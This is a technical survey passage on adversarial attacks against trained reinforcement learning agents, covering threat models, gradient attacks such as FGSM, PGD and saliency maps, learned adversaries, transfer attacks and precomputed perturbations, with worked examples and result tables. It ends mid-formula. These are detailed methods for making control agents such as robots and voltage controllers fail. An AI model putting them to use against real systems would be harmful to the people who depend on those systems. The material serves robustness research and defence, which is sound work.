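# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents and how they are compared with adversarial training baselines

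## Trained agents, their attackers and two kinds of baseline

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error a policy for choosing actions that earn reward. Such agents have beaten champions at Go and professional players at video games, and researchers have applied the method to robots, self-driving cars and power grids. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an agent, called the victim, fail. The adversary is the attacker's algorithm or, often, a second policy that the attacker trains. Attacks on trained agents start after the victim's training has ended, so the victim's policy stays fixed while the adversary searches for a weakness. Poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training itself, are a separate subject.

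The field grew out of work on image classifiers. Around 2013, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture, and by 2017 several groups had shown the same weakness in agents that play Atari games from the screen. An agent's errors also add up in a way a classifier's don't, because a bad action puts the agent in a new situation where the next mistake may do more harm.

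### A landing task as a decision process

In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) use the task of landing a spacecraft on a marked spot to illustrate their software for testing trained agents. At each moment, the agent receives the craft's position, angle and angular velocity, and whether its landing legs are touching the ground. The agent then fires the main engine, the left thruster, the right thruster or nothing, and earns reward for landing in the right place.

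The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$ (every physical situation the craft can be in), a set of actions $A$ (the four choices), a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s, a, s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. One exchange of action and observation is an environment step. Many agents receive only an observation of the state, which may be incomplete, and the task is then a partially observable Markov decision process. The distinction between state and observation hardly matters for a simulated lander with perfect instruments, but one family of attacks works by making the observation differ from the state.

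A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 100-point reward for landing 50 steps from now adds about 61 points to the return. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage of an action is $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. For example, a state in which the craft is falling a little too fast might have a value of 60 points. If firing the main engine there would make the expected return 70, that action has an advantage of +10.

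A learning algorithm has to estimate advantages from experience. The usual building block is $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which measures how much better one step turned out than the value estimate predicted. Common estimators sum these terms from step $t$ onward, giving later steps less weight.

### How PPO limits an update

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It belongs to the policy gradient methods, which make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Collecting experience is expensive, so one would like to make several passes over each batch. Without some restraint, though, repeated passes over the same data can push the policy so far that it collapses. PPO's remedy is to maximize this objective:

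$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights of the policy network, $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the batch, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action at step $t$. The ratio $\rho_t(\theta)$ is the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, so it starts at 1. (The original paper writes $r_t$ for the ratio, which can be confused with the reward.) The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer endpoint. A typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Attack papers also use $\epsilon$ for an unrelated quantity, the perturbation budget, which is the largest change an adversary may make to one observation.

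In the lander example, the old policy fired the main engine with probability 0.40, and the advantage was +10. If an update raised the probability to 0.60, the ratio would be 1.5 and the unclipped term 15. The clipped term would be 1.2 × 10 = 12, and the objective takes the smaller of the two. It already reaches 12 at a probability of 0.48, so this sample gives no incentive to raise the probability further. Taking the minimum matters when an update moves the probability in the wrong direction. If the advantage had been −10, the same rise to 0.60 would score −15 rather than the clipped −12, so the sample would still push the probability back down at full strength. Clipping does not strictly limit the change, because other samples in the batch can still push the probability past 0.48. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes clipping as an approximation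 to a trust region, which is an explicit limit on how far the policy may move.

Schulman and colleagues compared variants of PPO's training objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The variant without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39, worse than random, mainly because it scored very badly on one task.

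In each PPO training iteration, several copies of the environment run for a set number of steps, and the algorithm then makes its passes over the pooled data. With eight copies running for 256 steps each, one iteration uses 2,048 environment steps. The number of steps can therefore be thousands of times the number of iterations, and some papers use "iterations" to mean steps.

### What an attacker may change, know and aim for

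| What the attacker changes | Example in the landing task | How the harm arises |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The altimeter reads too high, so the craft brakes late | Only through a worse action; the true state is untouched |
| Actions | The policy picks the left thruster and the right one fires | The environment executes the wrong command |
| Dynamics | Wind rises during the descent | The right action leads to a different next state |
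| Another player's behaviour | A second craft hovers over the landing spot | Through moves that the rules allow |

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, divides attacks into those that alter the observation function and those that alter the transition function. Tampering with actions belongs to the second group because it changes what the victim's choices do. A false observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the victim's decision, whereas altered dynamics change the next state directly. From the victim's standpoint, another player is also part of the dynamics, but in practice attacks by another player deserve a separate category because they demand so much less of the attacker. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that a pedestrian can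 walk in front of a self-driving car's camera but cannot add noise to chosen pixels. The classification in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also includes attacks on the reward, but these matter only during training because a finished policy no longer uses its reward function.

Observation attacks need a limit, because an adversary that can report anything can trivially hide the true state from the victim. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a set $B(s)$ of permitted false reports for each state $s$. Usually the set holds everything within distance $\epsilon$ of the truth under some norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures only the largest single change, so every reading may shift by up to $\epsilon$ at once. A value of $\epsilon$ is hard to interpret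 without its units. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies the limit to raw sensor values, before any rescaling inside the victim, so a limit set for one robot does not carry over to another.

Attackers differ in what they know about the victim as well as in what they can do. A white-box attacker has the victim's network weights and can compute gradients through them, while a black-box attacker lacks this access. Papers use the terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. *ARB4WM* (2026) counts parameters, gradients and internal representations as white-box access, while *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term for an adversary that knows the global state and the victims' algorithms. "Black-box" covers an even wider range. The attacker in Gleave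 and colleagues' study can play against the victim without limit and watch its actions. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker computes perturbations on a substitute policy and applies them to the victim, but they often transfer poorly because they overfit the substitute. The most restricted attacker, in the demonstration-guided work, has only recordings of safe behaviour, possibly from another controller, and never queries the victim while preparing the attack.

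A black-box attack can be unrealistic even though it requires no knowledge of the weights, because the attacker may need the power to rewrite every sensor reading. White-box attacks are useful even where no outsider could carry them out, since a developer who has the weights can use such attacks to look for flaws that a weaker test would miss.

An untargeted attack tries to lower the victim's return, while a targeted one tries to bring about a particular behaviour, such as steering the craft into a chosen crater. Many observation attacks have the easier goal of changing the victim's next action. Gross and colleagues tested this on an agent that drives a car out of a valley, and mapped the states where a perturbation changed its action. Most were near the start or where the car was building momentum. However, a changed action does not necessarily lower the return, and such a map does not show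 whether the car still reached the top.

### Why a fixed victim makes the attack an ordinary learning problem

Consider first a game between two players, the adversary $\alpha$ and the victim $v$. The next state depends on both players' actions, and normally each player would have to reckon with the other's adapting. Once the victim's policy $\pi_v$ is fixed, its moves are just another source of chance in the environment, like wind. Gleave and colleagues use this to turn the game into a Markov decision process with a single decision-maker, whose transition function averages over what the victim will do:

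$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_v)$$

The adversary keeps its own actions and its own reward for winning. Any algorithm that can train an agent can now train an attacker.

The same step works for observation attacks, though the adversary's "action" is less obvious. It is the false state $\hat{s}$ that the victim will receive. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, build on a lemma from their earlier paper that defines the adversary's transition function as

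$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_{a} \pi_v(a \mid \hat{s})\; T(s' \mid s, a)$$

The victim chooses its action from the false state $\hat{s}$, but the next state depends on that action and the true state $s$. At every step the adversary's reward is minus the victim's, with a large penalty for any report outside $B(s)$. If the lander brakes with probability 0.9 when the altimeter reads 10 metres and 0.1 when it reads 12, the adversary can make braking unlikely by reporting 12, and it can learn when to do so.

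Under mild conditions, a Markov decision process has an optimal policy, so a worst possible adversary exists for every fixed victim. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) proves a matching result for adversaries described by the change they cause in the victim's policy. Zhang and colleagues computed the worst adversary in a small grid world, where the agent had to reach a target worth +1 and avoid traps worth −1. The adversary could report any neighbouring cell in place of the true one. An agent that was perfect without interference repeatedly walked into a trap. It used a lookup table instead of a neural network, so not every weakness of this kind comes from neural networks.

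In larger tasks the attacker has to learn by interacting with the environment, because the victim's policy is part of the dynamics and the attacker does not know it. *CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that learn from images, describes a loop in which the attacker runs the victim under the current perturbations, flips the sign of its rewards, updates the adversary with PPO or a similar algorithm, and repeats. Every round uses environment steps, so an attack's efficiency depends largely on how quickly the reinforcement learning algorithm learns. At this scale, the attack is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks for their neural-network adversary because it only approximates the worst case. A victim's score under a learned attack is therefore an upper bound on its worst-case score, and a high score may only mean that the search for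 an attack was poor.

The argument assumes that the victim's policy is fixed, because a victim that keeps learning changes the adversary's environment. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make a weaker case for online games, where a developer can retrain a beaten agent but needs a great many games to do it. The formulas above also assume that the victim acts on the current state alone. If the victim has memory, the contents of that memory are part of the state, and an adversary that cannot read them faces a partially observable problem. Several of the victims in Gleave and colleagues' experiments had memory, and the attack often worked on them anyway.

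### Two meanings of "adversarial training baseline"

An "adversarial training baseline" can be on either the attacker's or the victim's side. On the attacker's side, it is an adversary trained with plain PPO against a fixed victim, known as the PPO baseline attack. Gleave and colleagues trained theirs for 20 million environment steps, with a single reward at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. For them this was the new method, and the baselines were an opponent that moved at random, a limp one that exerted no force, and ordinary opponents trained by self-play. Wu and colleagues later used the PPO attack as the baseline to beat. Because the victim is part of the environment, an adversary that maximizes reward is exploiting the victim, so Wu and colleagues are only half right to argue that PPO by design does not train an agent to exploit an opponent's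 weakness. But plain PPO has no information about where the weakness lies and has to find it by trial and error, and newer methods try to supply that information.

On the victim's side, the baseline is an adversarially trained agent, which is exposed to attacks during training so that it can resist them later. Researchers test a new attack on this baseline rather than ranking the attack against it, and they usually test it on an undefended agent too. In Zhang and colleagues' test on a simulated two-legged walker, their learned attack cut an ordinary PPO agent's score from 4,472 to 1,086, but cut a hardened agent's score only from 4,487 to 2,908. The hardened agent was trained with a method that smooths the policy's responses to nearby observations, so hardened agents are a broader class than adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training itself also varies. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues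 (2026) note in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that attacks that are too strong during training can make the task unsolvable, while the agent learns little from attacks that are too weak. A result against an adversarially trained agent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attacks the agent was trained against.

The two kinds of baseline are easy to confuse because their vocabulary overlaps. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) refers to a "baseline victim" and a "baseline adversary" in the same experiment. "PPO" names a victim in Zhang and colleagues' tables and the attacker's algorithm in Wu and colleagues' paper. The software library that Gleave and colleagues used for PPO is called Stable Baselines.

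A table with victims in rows and attacks in columns makes it easy to compare both. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) uses this layout for a coin-collecting game. Its results also show that an attack can be a poor test of robustness. Every victim scored zero against a standard adversarial policy because the adversary had found that it could ruin the game for both players by collecting no coins, so those scores can't distinguish robust victims from fragile ones.

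## Changing a single observation with gradients

An attacker who has the victim's weights does not need to train an adversary. When a network learns, backpropagation calculates how a loss would change with each weight, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Backpropagation can also calculate the derivative of the loss with respect to each input. The attacker uses these derivatives to adjust the observation instead of the weights, so that the victim chooses a worse action. For a small Atari network, this takes one or two milliseconds and no environment steps.

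### A policy with three inputs

For example, a policy might take three numbers as input, $s = (0.1, 0.2, 0.4)$, and compute the score $w \cdot s$ with weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$. It picks action A when the score is positive and action B otherwise. Here the score is $0.2 - 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.2$, so it picks A. The gradient of the score with respect to $s$ is $w$, so raising the first number raises the score and raising the second lowers it.

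Suppose the perturbation budget is $\epsilon = 0.1$ under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The attacker does best by moving every number the full 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the score:

$$\hat{s} = s - \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w) = (0.0,\ 0.3,\ 0.3)$$

The score falls by $0.1 \times (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35$, to $-0.15$, and the action flips to B. A budget of 0.058 would have been enough. Random errors drawn uniformly between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ flip the action only about 7% of the time, because their effects partly cancel.

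For a linear score whose weights are all of similar size, the effect of a sign attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of random noise grows only with its square root. A typical Atari agent reads four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. With that many inputs, the sign attack would have about 290 times the effect of typical random noise. Neural networks are not linear, but Huang, Papernot and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) that these networks often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions, which is why the sign attack works on them.

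### What replaces the correct label

For image classifiers, this attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the classifier's weights and $\eta$ the change to the image. The loss $J$ is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, so the attack chooses $\eta$ to increase $J$.

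An agent's observations aren't labelled with the correct action, so Huang and colleagues use the victim's most probable action $a^*$ as the label. This assumes that the victim is good at its task. The loss is $J = -\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$, and raising it makes $a^*$ less likely.

A deep Q-network (DQN), a common kind of agent, needs an extra step. It estimates $Q(s,a)$ for each action and always takes the action with the highest value. That action therefore has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. A tiny change to the input hardly ever alters these probabilities, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues instead compute the attack using smooth probabilities, which they get by applying the softmax function, $e^{Q(s,a)} / \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$, to the Q-values. The agent still chooses the action with the highest Q-value.

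The attacker can also choose a bad action and make the victim more likely to take it, by lowering the loss for that action instead of raising the loss for the action the victim prefers. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, choose the action with the lowest Q-value. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) uses the same idea against a voltage controller, with a hypothetical "target policy" that favours the worst action and is used only to define the attack's loss.

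### Repeated steps and selected inputs

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single jump with several smaller ones:

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Proj}\left(x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k))\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and under the $\ell_\infty$ norm the projection clips each number to within $\epsilon$ of its true value. In the three-input example with $\alpha = 0.05$, two steps reach $(0.0, 0.3, 0.3)$ and clipping cancels the third. PGD gains nothing there because a linear policy has the same gradient everywhere. In a network, the gradient changes as the observation changes, so PGD can adjust the direction of each step by recomputing it. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, takes seven steps of 2 grey levels each within a budget of 4 levels out of 255, starting from a random point in the permitted range. Zhang and colleagues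 took ten steps with a budget of one grey level, and a DQN agent's score in the Atari game Bank Heist fell from 1,308 to 56.

The voltage-control paper describes PGD as a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that an agent that withstands it should also withstand weaker gradient attacks such as FGSM. For agents, this is only a rule of thumb. In *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, FGSM did more damage than PGD to a DQN agent on the lunar landing task. One likely reason is that PGD is better at raising the loss, which depends on the probability of a single action, whereas damage is measured by the agent's return.

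The saliency-map attack limits how many inputs change rather than how far each one moves. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, start from the matrix of derivatives $\partial F_j / \partial x_i$, where $F_j$ is the probability of class $j$, or of action $j$ when the target is an agent. For a chosen wrong answer $t$, each input $i$ gets a saliency value:

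$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The value is high when raising that input makes $t$ more likely and the alternatives less likely. The attack raises the input with the highest value by a fixed amount, recomputes the matrix, and repeats until the network outputs $t$ or too many inputs have changed. The same formula with the signs reversed finds inputs to lower. In the three-input example, this reversed formula would pick the first number, and lowering that number alone by 0.1 brings the score to zero, which is enough to stop the agent from choosing action A.

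In their experiments on handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues searched for pairs of pixels because too few single pixels met both conditions. The attack made the classifier output the chosen wrong digit 97% of the time and changed about 4% of the pixels on average.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, tested FGSM and the saliency map on a DQN agent learning to play Pong. They drew 100 observations from the agent's memory and tried to make the network rank a randomly chosen action above the action it currently ranked highest. The saliency map succeeded every time. FGSM's success rate fell by about one percent for every 100,000 observations of further training. These success rates count changed actions and don't measure how many points the agent would have lost.

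### Choosing what to optimise

An attacker wants to lower the agent's return, but a single pass through the policy network does not give the return. Every gradient attack therefore optimises a substitute objective, and different substitutes can fail differently.

The simplest attack lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action. Suppose the lander's Q-values are 70 for the main engine, 69 for the left thruster and 10 for doing nothing. An attack that suppresses the main engine may just switch the agent to the left thruster, whose Q-value is only one point lower. Any wrong label counts as a success against an image classifier, but Pattanaik and colleagues note that some actions are much worse than others. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025) argues more broadly that attacks computed from one sampled or top-ranked action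 miss weaknesses in the rest of the policy's distribution. The method also relies on the victim being competent, since making a poor agent's preferred action less likely may help it.

Raising the probability of the worst action is meant to cause the most harmful mistake, but a small perturbation may only raise it from 1% to 10%, and a DQN-style agent would still take the best action. Pattanaik and colleagues therefore try many step lengths along the gradient and keep the false observation that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. This beat the attack of Huang and colleagues on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a valley. Random sampling with the same check also beat it, which is less surprising given that the states in these tasks consist of only four and two numbers, and that the check uses Q-values, which the older attack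 does not.

Wang starts from the quantity an attacker would ideally minimise at one step, $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s + \delta)\, Q(s,a)$, which is the expected value of the action the victim takes after seeing the perturbed observation. An attacker often has no Q-values, so Wang replaces $Q(s,a)$ with $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. The two rank actions identically if the policy is optimal and its probabilities are a softmax of its Q-values. Wang compared the three objectives on PPO agents, using PGD throughout and averaging over 2,500 episodes:

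| Game | No attack | Random noise | Lower the favourite action | Raise the least likely action | Wang's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 99.4 | 98.7 | 11.2 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Space Invaders | 2,836 | 2,846 | 133 | 68 | 63 |
| Carnival | 4,387 | 4,389 | 766 | 524 | 542 |

Lowering the favourite action did the least damage in all three games, as the lander example suggests, though it still ruined the agents' performance. The other two objectives did nearly equal damage. Wang writes that the new attack is certain to make the agent take the worst action, but this holds only if the policy has the assumed form and the budget is large enough.

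Robots usually have continuous actions, such as a list of joint torques. For these, Zhang and colleagues propose the maximal action difference attack, or MAD, which looks for the false observation that changes the policy's action distribution the most. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the attack solves

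$$\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)}\ \left(\mu(s) - \mu(\hat{s})\right)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \left(\mu(s) - \mu(\hat{s})\right)$$

The gradient is zero at the true observation, where the difference is at its minimum, so the search needs some random noise to start. Zhang and colleagues justify the objective with a theorem that the return an agent can lose is at most a constant times the largest change in its action distribution. An agent whose action distribution barely changes therefore loses little return. However, a large change does not always reduce the return, since a humanoid robot may swing an arm differently and keep walking. The bound is also very loose, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the constant is nearly 20,000 times the largest reward for a single step.

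An attacker can try to measure harm directly by using the victim's critic, the network that estimated values during training. If the critic estimates Q-values, each step of the attack is

$$s^{k+1} = \text{Proj}\left(s^k - \alpha\, \nabla_{s^k} Q(s^0, \pi(s^k))\right)$$

The critic's first input is the true state $s^0$, and the false observation $s^k$ affects the critic's output only through the action it causes. Pattanaik and colleagues had let the false observation affect both inputs, so their gradient pointed partly towards observations to which the critic gave low values, whether or not they led to bad actions. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected version more successful.

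Even then, the attack is only as good as the critic, which may be poorly trained or erratic. PPO poses a further problem because its critic usually estimates only $V(s)$. Minimising $V(\hat{s})$ finds an observation to which the critic assigns a low value, but that observation may not provoke a bad action. For example, if a false observation suggests that a lander is about to crash, the agent may simply brake. Attacks through a critic are still used. In their 2026 work on reward-preserving attacks, Schott and colleagues pass the critic's gradient back through the policy network to obtain the perturbation.

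Zhang and colleagues' other proposal, Robust Sarsa, trains a new critic for the attack. Since the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can run it, record its states, actions and rewards, and fit a Q-function by minimising

$$\sum_i \left[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\right]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \left(Q(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q(s_i, a_i)\right)^2$$

The first sum makes the value of each action agree with the reward that followed plus the value of the next action. (Sarsa is an older algorithm named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.) The second sum penalises a critic whose estimate jumps when the action changes slightly, because such jumps would misdirect the attack. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two sums. Unlike MAD, Robust Sarsa requires environment steps and access to the rewards. Errors in the new critic can also misdirect the attack,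 and its Q-values don't account for later perturbations because they assume that the victim will receive true observations at every later step.

Zhang and colleagues ran these attacks on PPO agents controlling three simulated robots. The "own critic" column uses $V$:

| Victim and budget | No attack | Random noise | Own critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
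| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

The Walker2d agent would have seemed robust if Zhang and colleagues had tested it only with MAD. The critic attack did not harm the Humanoid agent. Combining MAD with Robust Sarsa lowered the scores a little further on Hopper and Humanoid, to 734 and 884, but not on Walker2d. A sensible test therefore runs several attacks with different objectives and reports the lowest score.

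### The 2017 Atari experiments

Most of this work builds on a study by Huang and colleagues, which they describe as the first to attack already trained agents with adversarial examples. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with DQN and two algorithms that train a policy directly, trust region policy optimization (TRPO, a forerunner of PPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five agents, kept at most three of the best, and averaged each result over ten episodes.

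Every combination was vulnerable. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. DQN agents were affected most, particularly in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. One limit of the experiment is that this budget is smaller than the step between neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit image (about 0.004), so saving the altered picture in that format would erase the attack. An attacker with this budget would have to change the numbers inside the agent's software, after the image had been converted.

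Huang and colleagues also tried versions of FGSM under two other norms. The $\ell_2$ version moves along the gradient itself rather than its sign, and the $\ell_1$ version concentrates its whole budget on the few pixels that matter most. In Pong, the $\ell_1$ attack added a fake ball below the real one. It did the most damage for a given $\epsilon$, but the comparison favours it because its total budget for an observation with $d$ inputs was $\epsilon d$, which permits every change the $\ell_\infty$ attack can make and more. In the three-input example, this budget is 0.3, and using all of it on the first number lowers the score by 0.6, compared with 0.35 for the sign attack.

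### Attacking a network the attacker cannot see

An attacker without the victim's weights can compute the perturbation on a substitute network, and it may also fool the victim. Huang and colleagues tested two cases of this transfer. In the easier one, the attacker knew the victim's training algorithm and architecture and trained a separate agent from a different random initialization. In the harder one, the substitute was trained with a different algorithm. The attacks weakened as the attacker knew less, but in most games even the harder case cut scores significantly, especially at larger budgets. Transfer worked best for the $\ell_1$ attack, which was nearly as effective across algorithms as with the victim's own weights. Perhaps this is because an $\ell_1$ attack can draw a fake ball, which fools any network that has learned to follow the ball, while a faint pattern over the whole screen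 depends more on the details of one network.

Behzadan and Munir found that more than 70% of the perturbations they made for one Pong DQN also affected a second. The second DQN had a similar architecture and learned from the same recorded experience, which a real attacker would rarely have.

Transfer attacks need a substitute agent, which can take a lot of computation to train. In Huang and colleagues' study, each TRPO agent trained for 2,000 iterations of 100,000 environment steps, and each A3C agent for 200 iterations of a million steps. Both come to 200 million steps and about two days of computing. An attacker without a ready-made substitute needs a similar amount of computing before producing the first perturbation, as well as a copy of the game to train in. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* shows one way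 to attack without querying the victim. It trains a learner alongside a score that separates the learner's states from those in recordings of safe behaviour. The attack then uses the learner as the substitute and the score to determine which direction leads to danger.

Some weaknesses may be shared across networks. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites 2023 work by Korkmaz in which even Atari agents trained for robustness remained vulnerable to perturbations along directions that do not depend on the policy.

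### Perturbations prepared in advance

All the attacks above compute a new perturbation for each observation during the game. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compute one pattern beforehand and add it to every observation the victim receives. The attacker records one episode and keeps the states where the choice of action matters most, judged by how widely the Q-values differ. The attacker then goes through these states one by one. If the current pattern fails to change the victim's action, the attacker adds the smallest extra change that does and trims the result to the perturbation budget. The process stops when the pattern changes the victim's action in 95% of the states.

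For a DQN agent playing Pong, preparing the pattern took 36 seconds. Adding it to an observation took 0.027 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 milliseconds to compute an FGSM perturbation. About 16 milliseconds remain between frames after the agent's own calculation, so FGSM is also fast enough. A ten-step PGD attack takes roughly ten times as long as FGSM, so it would take about 13 milliseconds against this agent but about 21 against the PPO agent, which is too slow.

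The stronger argument for a fixed pattern is that the attacker doesn't have to rewrite the agent's memory. The victim's observation is a stack of four frames, and FGSM needs the whole stack to compute a change. By then, three of the frames are already in memory, and the attacker would have to change them there. With a prepared pattern, the attacker can alter each frame as it arrives. One version uses the same pattern for every frame, so the attacker doesn't need to track a frame's position in the stack. This version took longer to prepare, at 138 seconds.

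With a budget of 0.01, these attacks destroyed the performance of agents trained with DQN, PPO and A2C (a close relative of A3C) on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The only exception was the PPO agent on Freeway. Random noise of the same size had little effect.

A perturbation computed in advance can also steer an agent toward a chosen action. The 2024 survey by Schott and colleagues describes CopyCAT, which computes a separate pattern for each action, chosen to make that action as likely as possible over a set of recorded observations. The attacker can then add the pattern for the action they want, with no further computation. According to the survey, preparation takes tens to thousands of passes through the network, and such attacks are less effective because the patterns are not fitted to the current observation.

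Tekgul and Marchal's Atari results are consistent with that, since FGSM did the most damage there. But on the simulated Walker2d robot, the fixed pattern beat FGSM once the budget reached 0.12. Both attacks had to use the PPO agent's estimate of $V$, and they needed a budget of about 0.2 to fool the agents effectively, so FGSM's gradients may have been computed for the wrong objective. Tekgul and Marchal suggest maximising the change in the policy's action distribution instead, as MAD does, but leave that to future work.

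## Attacking only some moments or some features

Huang and colleagues attacked Atari agents in 2017 by altering every frame, though much of this was unnecessary. In Pong, the paddle's direction hardly matters while the ball is at the far end of the screen, but a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses a point. An attacker who can recognise such moments can alter only those frames.

A standard identity in reinforcement learning shows what the attacker should look for. If $\pi$ is the victim's normal policy, $\pi'$ is its behaviour under attack and $J$ is the expected return, the loss is

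$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The sum runs over the states and actions that occur under attack. At steps where the attacker does nothing, the victim follows $\pi$ and its advantage averages zero, so all of the loss comes from the attacked steps. Each attacked step contributes according to how much worse the induced action is than the victim's usual choice.

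Suppose a lander's descent takes 20 steps and normally earns an undiscounted return of 100 points. For the first 15 steps, the craft is high enough to correct any mistake, so wrong actions don't reduce the return. In the last five, each wrong action reduces it by 12 points. An attacker who forces wrong actions in only those five steps, a quarter of the total, cuts the return to 40, the same as an attacker who forces them at all 20.

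The attacker rarely knows the advantages, so a practical rule needs a stand-in for them.

### Rules with a threshold

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, used the victim's own value estimate to decide when to attack. They added an FGSM perturbation to the frames seen by an A3C agent playing Pong only when $V(s)$, computed from the unaltered frame, exceeded 1.4, aiming to attack when the agent was close to scoring. This used about 120 perturbations per episode and did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, which used about 125.

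But a high value does not mean the next action matters. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the agent will score whatever it does. The threshold also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a setting of 1.4 is not meaningful in another game.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked instead at how strongly the victim prefers one action to another. Their rule is to attack when

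$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s) \ \geq\ \beta$$

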